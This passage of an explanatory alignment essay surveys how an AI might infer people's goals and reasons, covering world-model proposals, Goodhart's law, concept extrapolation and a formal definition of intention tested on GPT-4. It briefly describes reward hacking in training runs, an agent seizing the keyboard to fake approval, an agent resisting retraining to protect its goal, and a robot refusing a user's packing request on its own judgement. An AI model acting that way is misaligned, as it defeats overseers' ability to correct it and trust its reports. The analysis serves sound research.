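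*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development. By contrast, natural selection could not give humans a motive to pursue genetic fitness directly, because people had no concept of it until recently. But an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw reward hacking in training runs, meaning that models found ways to score well without doing what the developers intended. Those models could follow instructions in plain English, so poor language comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

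Steiner presented the scheme as a post-mortem, not a solution. It seemed to help an AI take the intentional stance in everyday cases, such as working out what to do when someone wants to go to the gym, but it did not ensure that the AI would interpret people as they would want it to. The AI might also learn a wrong concept that fits every training example. For example, a program that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur will fail on a hairless dog and may accept a fur coat. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* mentions that researchers could test whether a concept carries over to new settings or look for it in the network's weights. The second check requires a formal specification of the concept, which researchers lacked in the first place.

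### Finding the person by a formula

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), by three participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, replaces the sentence with a mathematical definition of an agent and its goal. The design has four parts. A world model learns only to predict observations. An "Agentometer" searches that model for the operator, the person the AI is supposed to serve, and estimates her policy. A "Utiliscope" converts the estimated policy into probabilities for different utility functions, each of which scores sequences of the world model's internal states. An "action selector", a hand-written search procedure, looks for the actions whose predicted results score highest.

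The definition comes from Vanessa Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, and the design is a simplified relative of her PreDCA proposal. It measures how competent a policy π is at achieving a goal U by comparing it with policies drawn at random:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π, according to U)

"Does as well" refers to expected utility across the environments the agent might be in. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, g is 10. The probability of each goal then depends on its competence score and on K(U), its Kolmogorov complexity in bits:

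P(U) ∝ 2^g(π | U) × 2^−K(U)

Suppose the woman at the junction walks north to the café every morning for a month. The invented numbers below show how the formula weighs three explanations.

| Possible goal | Random policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the café every morning | About 1 in a billion | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Walk north every morning | About 1 in 17 million | 24 | 16 | 8 |
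| Stay away from the café | Nearly all | 0 | 21 | −21 |

The café gets a probability of 0.8 and walking north gets 0.2. The third goal is practically ruled out, because random actions would almost always avoid the café better than hers do.

A commenter asked whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity rules this out. The reply was that the method also assumes people are fairly good at getting what they want. This normative assumption excludes the perverse planner, but it works less well for a person who keeps missing an eleven o'clock bedtime. Few random policies would stay up until two every night, so the formula would rate this person as highly competent at staying up late. Under the proposal, explaining irrational behaviour as incompetence should be simpler than adding exceptions to the goal. This is plausible for occasional slips, but less so for regular failures, which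 look like the pursuit of a different goal.

The inferred goal also depends on how competence is weighted against simplicity. Suppose again that the woman's whole policy has a complexity of a million bits, and that a random policy becomes half as likely with each extra bit. The goal "do exactly what she does" then has a g of about a million, but subtracting the roughly million bits needed to describe it leaves a total near zero. A goal that takes 1,000 bits and has a g of 5,000 totals 4,000, so it is preferred. But if designers counted competence twice, the copying goal would total about a million and the sensible one only 9,000. The proposal is to set this balance through experiments on simpler agents. Another suggestion is to make very high values of g less likely, since people are not perfect planners.

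Nobody knows how a neural network's world model would represent a person, or how to extract that representation. The three researchers thought it was unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations that such a network runs. Kosoy's theory includes a mathematical tool for this, but not yet a practical method. It is also unclear how long the sequences of states should be, because scoring the whole history of the universe is impractical and a few seconds are too short for most of what people value. The researchers did build a working example, but with only a handful of possible policies, environments and goals.

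The search could also find the wrong agent, such as a chess program, which has simpler goals than a person and may pursue them more competently. PreDCA narrows the search to agents that helped bring the AI into existence, but this test would have to exclude thermometers and chess programs every time.

Another commenter noticed that the design could keep the AI from asking people what they want. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that people want a drastic plan, which is worth 100 if they want it and −100 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 20 on average, while asking first and obeying the answer is worth 60. But if the Utiliscope passes on only its current average, the action selector will score the plan at 20 whatever people answer. With a 0.6 chance of a yes, asking then seems to be worth only 0.6 × 20, or 12, so the AI goes ahead without asking.

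Steiner liked the proposal's general direction but thought the AI should model people the way they want to be modelled. What it learns about someone's preferences would then influence how it interprets that person. For instance, a person might want the AI to treat their late nights as lapses. So the AI could need one model of people for predicting them and another for deciding what they want. Neither Steiner nor the proposal's supporters knew how to formalise this.

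### Tampering with the reports

Both proposals still depend on evidence that a capable agent can interfere with. In Steiner's scheme, people type captions that teach the system which words go with which states. A critic objected that the agent might therefore try to receive the text "you did what we wanted", and the easiest way might be to take over the keyboard.

Two concepts fit the captions used in training, "the books are in the box" and "someone is about to type that the books are in the box". The second can fit better. If the typist gets one caption in twenty wrong, the first concept is right at most 95 per cent of the time, while a model of the typist may also predict some of the mistakes. Steiner accepted that this was a serious problem and that it came from training on captions, since the most accurate way to predict a caption is to model the physical process that produces it.

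But the captions are only part of the training. The system also has to compress ordinary text and sensory data into the same representation, which rewards it for finding patterns that language shares with the world. Steiner argued that if an agent seized the keyboard, the sentence that best described its state in that representation would be something like "the AI is just sitting there", not one about satisfied human values. The forged text would therefore not move the world in the direction the designer had asked for.

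Steiner doubted this would hold indefinitely, because with enough data and computing power the system would discover the link between the text and the keyboard during this part of the training too. It might still keep descriptions separate from the things they describe, but Steiner was not sure this would be enough. The wording of the request also matters, because "You did what we wanted" gives the agent a reason to change what people want. Steiner therefore preferred to refer to human values as they stood at a fixed date.

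Other researchers have suggested that the agent should pursue the goal people would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as standing still and waiting for instructions. Such an agent would gain nothing by taking over the keyboard, because the imagined instructions would stay the same. But it may ignore a real correction if it thinks nobody would have made that correction in the imagined case.

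### Optimising a learned concept too hard

Even without tampering, an agent that searches hard enough may find states that fit its concept but not ours. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once something optimises the measure hard.

Steiner hoped that small errors in the direction representing the wish would do little harm, but they can matter when an agent is able to push an irrelevant feature to extreme values. Suppose a state has two coordinates, the share of books in the box, which cannot exceed 1, and how glossy the room looks. People care only about the first, but the agent has learned to score a state as the first plus 0.01 times the second. If glossiness stays between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.01, too small to notice. If a powerful agent can raise glossiness to 1,000, a room with no books in the box scores 10, while a tidy room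 of ordinary glossiness scores about 1.

An agent can also overestimate a plan's value simply because it picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the error grows as it compares more plans. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0, and its estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will seem to be worth about 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9.

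*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* defines this pattern precisely as a case where a proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the situations a reference policy encounters, but optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy does. As a remedy, the definition suggests keeping the agent close to the situations where the correlation holds. This would make an agent meant to find plans nobody has tried much less useful, though a household robot would lose little.

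How badly Goodhart's law affects a learned concept depends on how the agent uses it. An image generator that returns the face to which it assigns the highest probability produces an ordinary human face, but a search for the picture that makes a face detector respond most strongly may produce something that doesn't look like a face at all. Steiner's agent is closer to the search, because it pushes the world as far as possible along one direction. Goodhart's law would affect the concept less if the agent aimed for a typical tidy room.

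Steiner later questioned the usual way of stating the problem, which compares an AI's values with a person's one true set of values. If observation cannot identify such a set, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, every scheme fails by that standard. Steiner instead proposed comparing the reasonable interpretations of a person with one another. On this approach, the robot should be wary of a plan that scores very well under one interpretation and very badly under the rest.

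Steiner's *Goodhart* also offers practical measures. If a trainer rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear it into smaller pieces. The trainer can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before giving the reward, which is simple but laborious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that closing such loopholes one at a time is a doubtful strategy, because AI systems are getting better at finding new ones much faster than people are getting better at closing them. That argument is strongest where people inspect only the result, and weaker where someone can restrict how hard the agent searches.

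### When the world model changes

An agent that keeps learning may revise the concepts in which its designers stated the goal. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) uses the example of mass. An object has one mass in Newton's physics, but in special relativity the word could mean either the object's mass at rest or a quantity that grows with its speed. The two are practically equal at walking pace, but at 60 per cent of the speed of light the second is 25 per cent larger. An agent told to increase the mass in a laboratory would have to decide, without guidance from its Newtonian training, whether making things move faster counts.

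Retraining can break a reward function even when the agent's beliefs stay the same, because the network may encode those beliefs differently. Suppose one version of a network records 90 per cent confidence that the books are in the box as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still rewards a high first number will now favour leaving the books on the sofa. An agent that foresaw this might try to protect its goal by preventing its retraining. Designers can remove that motive by having the agent plan as if it will always use its present model, but they still have to update the reward function whenever the model changes.

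The most hopeful answer is that good concepts do not change much. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth and others are developing, the world has a structure that makes some concepts efficient for almost any mind, so an advanced AI's concepts should largely match ours or be ones we could learn. Wentworth still sees the remaining gap as a central problem. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of one of his essays, as AI systems approach omniscience, what people can do with them becomes limited by the interface between the user's abstractions and the AI's. "Book" is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but "what this person values" is a weaker one. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* concedes that people may be too incoherent for the latter phrase to refer to anything definite.

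Armstrong's own approach is to have the AI extend its concepts to new situations and generate several candidate versions of its goal. He argued that this would partly solve the symbol grounding problem. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. Its designers might want happy people or videos of happy people. The AI can count both goals, with diminishing returns on each. It may then produce far too many videos, but it will also make people happy.

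Wentworth objected that there would be exponentially many candidates, not two. If 20 yes-or-no details are unsettled, there are about a million (2²⁰) versions of the goal. If only one of them involves happy people, and the AI weights them all equally, it puts about a millionth of its effort into happiness.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that the number of candidates involving happy people would also grow exponentially, so together they might receive enough weight for the AI to bring about a fair amount of happiness. In the example, if 17 of the 20 details make no difference to whether people are happy, then 2¹⁷ of the 2²⁰ versions, or one in eight, are acceptable. A further reply was that this argument works only if most of the extra details are irrelevant. If they matter, the total number of candidates grows much faster than the number of good ones. Even irrelevant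 details spread the training examples more thinly, which lets more bad candidates fit them.

The disagreement is therefore about proportions, which the argument alone cannot settle. The natural abstraction hypothesis supports Pope's reply, since a natural concept should cover a large share of the candidates. But another commenter noted that Armstrong's proposal tries to make a good outcome likely without really grounding the symbol "happy". The scheme also relies on diminishing returns, so it would fail if one of the unwanted goals were incompatible with human happiness in any amount.

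### A world model without an agent

All these schemes would be easier if people could read the world model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a readable world model would be enough even if the agent's plans and motives remained opaque, because designers could find the concept they wanted, discard the rest of the agent, and train or write a new planner aimed at that concept.

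This assumes that the model stores its information about a subject in one accessible place, and the evidence for that is mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers about the tower were consistent with the new location, but its answers about Rome did not mention the tower. More capable systems may benefit more from connecting their information. For example, an AI that argues with its opponent during a chess game can play better if it uses what it learns from the argument to predict the opponent's moves.

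*Research Agenda* (September 2025) proposes building a readable world model with no agent attached, which would avoid the need to decode a neural network. The builders would find the model by compressing a large body of data, since the shortest description should state each regularity once and reuse it, as a programmer defines a function once and calls it many times. They would measure length in a language that people can already read, such as Python. If the compressor needed unfamiliar concepts, the shortest way to define them would be through a chain of simple steps from familiar ones, which a person could follow. A large neural network would be a long definition, since each parameter would add to the length.

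The agenda divides the work into three problems. The first is learning which higher-level concept a set of details belongs to, such as learning that a set of cells makes up a person. The second is recognising a known concept when its details change, such as the front page of a newspaper, which describes different events each day. The third is sorting raw data into sets from which a program can learn concepts. This problem is circular, because the program needs sorted data to learn concepts and needs concepts to sort the data. In 2025, the agenda had a developed theory for only the first problem.

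One of the four main objections commenters raised was that a good world model needs an agent to build it. They argued that there are endless facts to learn about the wrinkles in shirts, and only something with goals can decide which are worth learning. The reply was that people can supply the goals, by choosing the training data and by combining the model's concepts when they need a new one. This reply is convincing for a model of a chosen subject, but less so for a model of everything.

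A researcher in program induction, in which computers learn programs from examples, objected that the agenda needed a revolution in that field. The researcher added that others there had pursued similar ideas for decades. The reply was that this was like calling the car a revolution in horse breeding, because new tools can make an old problem easier. The researcher still could not see which new tools would do so.

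The third objection was that somebody could attach a planner to the finished model and turn it into a powerful agent. The agenda proposed to limit this risk by sharing dangerous details only with trusted people, but the commenter pointed out that AI developers have a poor record of keeping such resolutions.

The last objection is the most relevant to human goals. People shape the world, so a model that predicts the world well has to include models of people and other agents. If these models are detailed enough, some of the simulated agents might realise that they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. The agenda's simplest defence is to leave agents out of the data and model only subjects such as physics and biology. Such a model might help scientists develop new medical treatments, but it would contain no representation of human wants, so a designer could not use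 it to give an agent the goal of satisfying them.

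## Inferring the reason an act was done

Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that the woman wants her books in the box, but the box is full and five books are left over. The robot has to know her reason to tell which alternatives would work. If she is clearing the room for painters, it can put the rest in a cupboard or cover them with a dust sheet, but if she is giving the books away, she needs a second box.

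The reason for an act also distinguishes what the person is aiming at from the act's side effects. If she is packing to clear the sofa, the dust she raises and the weight of the box are only side effects. If the robot infers that she is packing because the painters are coming, it can also infer that she would want to hear that they have cancelled.

### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acted. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a British finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce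 the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. An adviser who thought she wanted to reduce obesity might propose more sport in schools, which would not help the company.

Motivating reasons can be false. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona in the mistaken belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. Even if infidelity could ever count in favour of killing someone, it doesn't here, because she was faithful. The fact that he *believes* she was unfaithful explains the killing, and this fact is distinct from both his motivating reason and any reason that would favour the act.

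Strictly speaking, a goal such as clearing the room is not a motivating reason in this sense, because it is not a consideration in light of which someone acts.

### Anscombe's "Why?" and Davidson's "because"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe characterised intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells her best-known example. A man is moving his arm up and down. Why? He is operating a pump. Why? He is pumping water into a house. Why? The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people inside to bring about world peace. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that these answers reverse the order of the man's planning, which starts from his goal and works back to the means.

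A robot with a good world model could construct a similar series by predicting the effects of the arm movements. But its series would include effects the man never had in mind, such as wear on the pump. On Anscombe's account, he isn't wearing out the pump intentionally if he sincerely replies that he didn't know he was doing it.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), Donald Davidson analyses a reason as a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to turn on the light, and a belief that this action is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

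Davidson's main argument is that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. One encyclopedia gives the example of Larry, who goes to a barber's shop that also sells cream soda. He wants both a haircut and a soda, but he goes because he wants the haircut. Davidson argued that only causation can account for this "because", since the wish for a haircut caused the trip and the wish for a soda did not.

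Davidson saw that causation alone is not enough. A climber might want to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and the thought might unnerve him so much that he loses his grip. His wish would then cause the man's fall, but he would not have dropped him intentionally. Some philosophers have proposed ways to exclude such cases. Others reject the causal view and distinguish the reasons a person acted on from those they merely had by asking what the person would have done without each reason. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted dull, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health.

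### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar "what if" question into a formal definition of intention that can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to him and the fire costs him 4, so he gains 6 by burning the garage.

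| What is guaranteed if Bob does not burn the garage | Value to him of not burning it | At least as good as burning it (6)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The insurance payment | 10 | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 | No |

Bob therefore intended to get the payment. Destroying the car was a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. If the result of any step were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of these results, including staying switched on, which nobody gave it as a goal.

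The reason for an act depends on the agent's own model of the world. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle are different people.

The law sometimes uses a wider notion of intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it "indirectly" intends the passengers' deaths, which are nearly certain but not part of the aim. Ward and colleagues set out to define only direct intent. Ordinary speech can also count side effects as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. This person poisons the residents intentionally,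 without having intended or wanted to harm them. An observer would need the wider notion to judge blame, but a helper looking for a substitute for the act needs the narrower one, because a substitute can leave out the side effects.

### Several reasons at once

The approximate definition fails when someone acts for several reasons and no single one is enough. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If any one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4 and she would still give, so the definition implies that she intended none of the three.

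The refined definition allows an outcome to count as intended as part of a set. If two of the benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, which is more than 7. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes the test, so she intended each of them. The definition also requires that no smaller set would pass, which excludes the newsletter she gets but doesn't care about. A set of two benefits and the newsletter fails because the two benefits pass without it.

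The approximate definition would already give the right answer if each benefit were worth only 2. Giving would then be worth 6 − 5 = 1, while one guaranteed benefit would make keeping the money worth 2.

A further refinement deals with chance. Ward and colleagues mention a woman who waters her plants so that they will grow. Suppose growth is worth 10 to her, watering subtracts 2, and rain, which would make the plants grow anyway, has a probability of one half. She must decide before she knows whether it will rain, so watering is worth 8 and not watering is worth 5. If growth were guaranteed on dry days, not watering would be worth 10. A guarantee for rainy days would add nothing, since the plants grow then anyway. The refined definition therefore looks for the smallest set of circumstances, as well as of outcomes, in which a guarantee is enough to make the alternative at least as good. Here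 those circumstances are the dry days, so she intentionally made the plants grow only if the day turned out dry.

In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes in question if they belong to a set Y for which some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W]

U is the agent's total utility. W is the set of circumstances in which the guarantee applies, and "fixed" means that the outcomes in Y are what they would have been under π. Both Y and W must be as small as possible.

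### Reading intentions from a causal diagram

Ward and colleagues state the full definition in a structural causal influence model, which combines a world model with a utility function. The model is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables directly affect others. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are facts about the world. The value of each fact or utility is a function of the variables that point to it, and background variables with known probabilities add chance. Bob's decision has arrows to the payment and to Alice's car. The payment has an arrow to his utility, but the car does not.

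They proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. So an agent cannot intend what it believes it can't influence. An earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, did not rule this out. For example, a video app might score a point whenever a film is playing, and its user might sometimes fall asleep with the app on. If the app scores highest when the user falls asleep, the earlier definition implies that the app intends the film to play on while the user sleeps, although it can't make the user fall asleep.

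A path in the diagram shows only that an intention is possible. If Bob also enjoys the warmth of the fire, and this is worth 1 to him, the diagram has a path from the fire through the warmth to his utility. Burning the garage is now worth 7, while guaranteed warmth without a fire is worth 1. He would still burn the garage if he could have the warmth without a fire, so the warmth wasn't his reason for burning it.

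A robot trying to infer someone's reasons for an act can use a world model to work out what the act could have affected. This rules out anything the act could not have influenced, but the robot needs another source of information to tell which of the remaining effects the person cared about.

### Testing for intentions by intervening

An observer rarely knows an agent's utility function or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. The observer fixes a set of outcomes and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and fixing any smaller set would have made no difference, the agent intended those outcomes.

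Ward and colleagues proved that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention. The agent must also prefer its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better. Without these assumptions, a change in behaviour may be little evidence of intention. A thermostat stops heating when something else keeps the room warm, so the behavioural definition could attribute an intention to it. They accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that better fit the description of a rational agent.

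They first applied the test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, changed course when the coin moved, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. Before the coin moved, both agents would have run right and ended up with it. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, since nobody could check every combination of outcomes that included it.

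Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt, or changing what the user said, so that some outcome had already happened.

| Situation | Outcome they fixed | What GPT-4 did | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a possible heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommended aspirin instead of telling the user to seek help | It had intended the user to get help |
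| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting | It had intended this |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Kept hinting at bananas | It had not intended "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moved on to "banana" | It had intended "monkey" as a means |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refused instead of translating | It had intended the user to learn this |

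The last result is doubtful. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it might really have intended to teach the user.

The heart attack result has a similar weakness. A guarantee is supposed to change only one outcome, but a sentence in a prompt also gives the model new information. News of an ambulance might change the best medical advice whatever GPT-4 was trying to achieve. These were demonstrations with a few prompts rather than measurements, so they are more useful for showing how to apply the test than for showing what GPT-4 intended.

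### Disagreement about the definition

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and lists Ward and colleagues' work among the recent attempts. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition so that accidentally misleading someone does not count as deception. However, it looks for intent in a system's design and treats an outcome as intentional if it is the reason the algorithm has its structure, which moves the question from the system to its designers.

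*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a different standard, the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require planning, so a program that learned by trial and error, without a world model, might meet it. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) follows Anscombe, for whom a single intention unites past motives, present action and future aims. It denies that any existing machine-learning system has this capacity.

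In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the scores to decide how much oversight it needs. They have not yet validated the scale. It also does not address which outcome a system intended, so even a perfect score would not distinguish Bob's insurance payment from Alice's car.

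The dispute over whether machines have intentions matters little for inferring human reasons, since people plainly have intentions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a difficulty that does apply to people, which is that an observer has to choose the candidate goals and the variables that describe the situation before measuring whether someone has a goal. The paper examines a related definition, which measures how well assuming that a system is pursuing some goal predicts its behaviour, as with a mouse in a grid that may or may not have the goal of eating cheese. It expresses doubt that formal methods can easily settle the observer's choices. Ward and colleagues' test has the same limit. If the observer's diagram has a variable for "book in box" but none for "book given away", no intervention on that diagram will show that she is giving the books away.

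Experiments also show that an agent can have more than one reason for taking a useful step towards its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always fetched a key when it needed to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced its behaviour. An observer who saw only the first task would have concluded that the agent fetched the key only to open the door.

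### From artificial agents to people

The researchers could move the coin or the door and run the program again, but nobody can rerun the evening before the fire with Bob guaranteed a payment. An observer can sometimes wait for the relevant change to happen on its own, for instance by seeing whether the woman stops packing when the painters cancel. A robot could also simulate the change in its model of her. But if the painters' visits and her gifts to charity have always fallen in the same week, the records used to build the model provide little basis for predicting what she would do if only one of them took place.

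A helper has one advantage over a spectator because it can make offers. It could ask, "Shall I cover the rest with a dust sheet?" This offer is a small version of Ward and colleagues' guarantee, since it proposes to protect the books without any more packing. If she accepts and stops, she was probably packing to protect them. If she says no and asks for another box, protecting them was not enough. The helper needs to ask only one question to get this evidence, though it is imperfect because people accept offers out of politeness and decline them out of habit.

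People are also not robustly optimal. The woman may keep packing after the painters cancel because she has already started or hasn't read their message, and the test would then wrongly imply that their visit was never her reason. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) found that people could infer others' goals despite seeing them make mistakes, and that a model with separate mistakes in goals, plans and actions helped explain how. A robot could use a similar model, but it would need assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Interventions can't supply those assumptions, because a person who had the opposite wants and chose actions that worked against them would respond to every guarantee just as the woman does.

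Larry's trip to the barber shows another difference between people and ideal agents. Suppose the haircut and the soda are each worth 5 to him and the trip itself is worth −2, so going is worth 8 in total. If he were guaranteed one of the two without going, staying at home would be worth only 5, but if he were guaranteed both, it would be worth 10. By the definition based on utility, he therefore intended to get both, yet he went only for the haircut. The definition assumes that an agent takes everything it values into account, so it can't represent a reason that someone had but did not act on.

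The behavioural version does better here. If Larry would stay at home if offered a haircut there, but would still go out if offered a soda there, the behavioural version implies that he intended only the haircut. An ideal agent would have gone out for the soda anyway, since it was worth the trip. So the two versions differ exactly where Larry falls short of the ideal, and the behavioural version, which depends on what he would actually do, matches Davidson's "because".

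Both versions deal only with outcomes, and many reasons are not outcomes. The woman packs because the painters are coming, but her packing does not affect whether they come, so their visit cannot be an outcome she intends. To check whether the visit is her reason, an observer has to vary whether the painters are coming, as in the example of Mary and the asparagus.

Promises are even harder to infer as reasons. Suppose a man visits his mother every Sunday because he promised to. He would still go if his sister guaranteed that their mother would have company, or if someone guaranteed that she would have her shopping. An observer could add "promise kept" to the diagram, but it is unclear what it would mean to guarantee that outcome if he stayed at home. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road, purely because that is the rule, presents the same problem. An observer who tested only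 outcomes such as fines and accidents might conclude that the driver had no reason to stop.

Even when the test correctly identifies the outcome a person intended, it may not show why they wanted it. Davidson's example is James, who goes to church to please his mother. He would stay at home if something else were certain to please her just as much, so the test correctly implies that he intended to please her. It does not show whether he enjoys pleasing her or considers it his duty. The difference would matter to a helper on a Sunday when James could do something he enjoys more.

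Asking people why they did something is often easier than inferring the reason. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of the answers people give. They explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, such as a habit, and intentional behaviour mostly by the beliefs, desires and values on which the person acted, but sometimes by the background to those reasons. A robot deciding what to do with five leftover books would learn little from background such as "I was brought up to be tidy". If the person instead gave the reason "I promised my sister she would have them by Friday", the robot could rule out both the cupboard and the dust sheet.

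## Whether an artificial agent can act for good reasons

Suppose the robot has worked out that the woman is giving her books away, and it notices a library stamp in one of them. It points this out, and she tells it to pack the book anyway. The robot now knows her goal, so it can't decide what to do by learning more about what she wants. It can pack the book because she wants it packed, or leave it out because the book isn't hers to give.

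Stuart Russell, whose group developed assistance games, wants AI systems to serve people's goals while remaining unsure what those goals are. Some philosophers want an agent that also judges whether a goal is worth serving.

### Serving goals and judging them

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) reply directly to Russell. They welcome his proposal as an improvement on what he calls the "standard model", in which a machine pursues whatever fixed objective people give it. Under the standard model, a machine that finds efficient means to a pointless end is intelligent. On Russell's view, it would also be intelligent if people happened to want that end. Wright and Sparks would rather have an agent that responds to normative reasons when it adopts its ends.

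They think this would also explain why an agent should be uncertain. In Russell's design, uncertainty about people's goals gives the machine an incentive to ask before it acts, which Wright and Sparks consider ad hoc. An agent that reflected on which ends are good would have grounds for doubt even if it knew exactly what the woman wanted. But it could also become overconfident about what is good and then give her objections less weight than before.

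Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, compares two models of a rational person that a helper might use, which lead to different kinds of help. In the economic model, a rational person has stable, consistent preferences and chooses suitable means to satisfy them. In a model based on Aristotle, a person can also be irrational by having bad ends.

| Person | Help under the economic model | Help under the Aristotelian model |
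|---|---|---|
| Ebenezer consistently neglects everything else for money | Make him richer | Steer him towards an amount of money that fits a good life |
| Sherlock judges that he should give up a drug but keeps taking it | Find out which he truly prefers, which might mean helping him accept his drug use | Treat his judgement as his goal and help him act on it |
| Carnegie gives to charity because he thinks he should, but hates doing it | Perhaps none, since he acts on his choice | Help him come to feel differently about giving |
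| Emma acts on whim | Help her discover what she prefers | Teach her which ends are good for her and why |

Sherlock's case supports the Aristotelian model most strongly because he already agrees that he should stop taking the drug. An economist could say that he has a second-order preference not to want it. But if rationality requires only consistency, a helper could make his preferences consistent equally well by removing that second-order preference or by removing the craving. The Aristotelian model adds a normative assumption that favours his judgement over his behaviour.

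Ebenezer's case is harder, since he doesn't think he has a problem. Sparks and Wright distinguish interpreting someone's goal from assisting with it. Ebenezer might have complete authority over what his goal is, but not over whether an AI helps him achieve it. Similarly, the robot can accept that the woman wants the library book in the box and still decline to pack it.

Russell also rejects a perfectly loyal AI, because it might help its owner harm other people. The remaining disagreement is about what should limit that loyalty. If only human preferences count, an AI has no basis to object when a whole society prefers something bad. Sparks and Wright argue that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, including the slaves.

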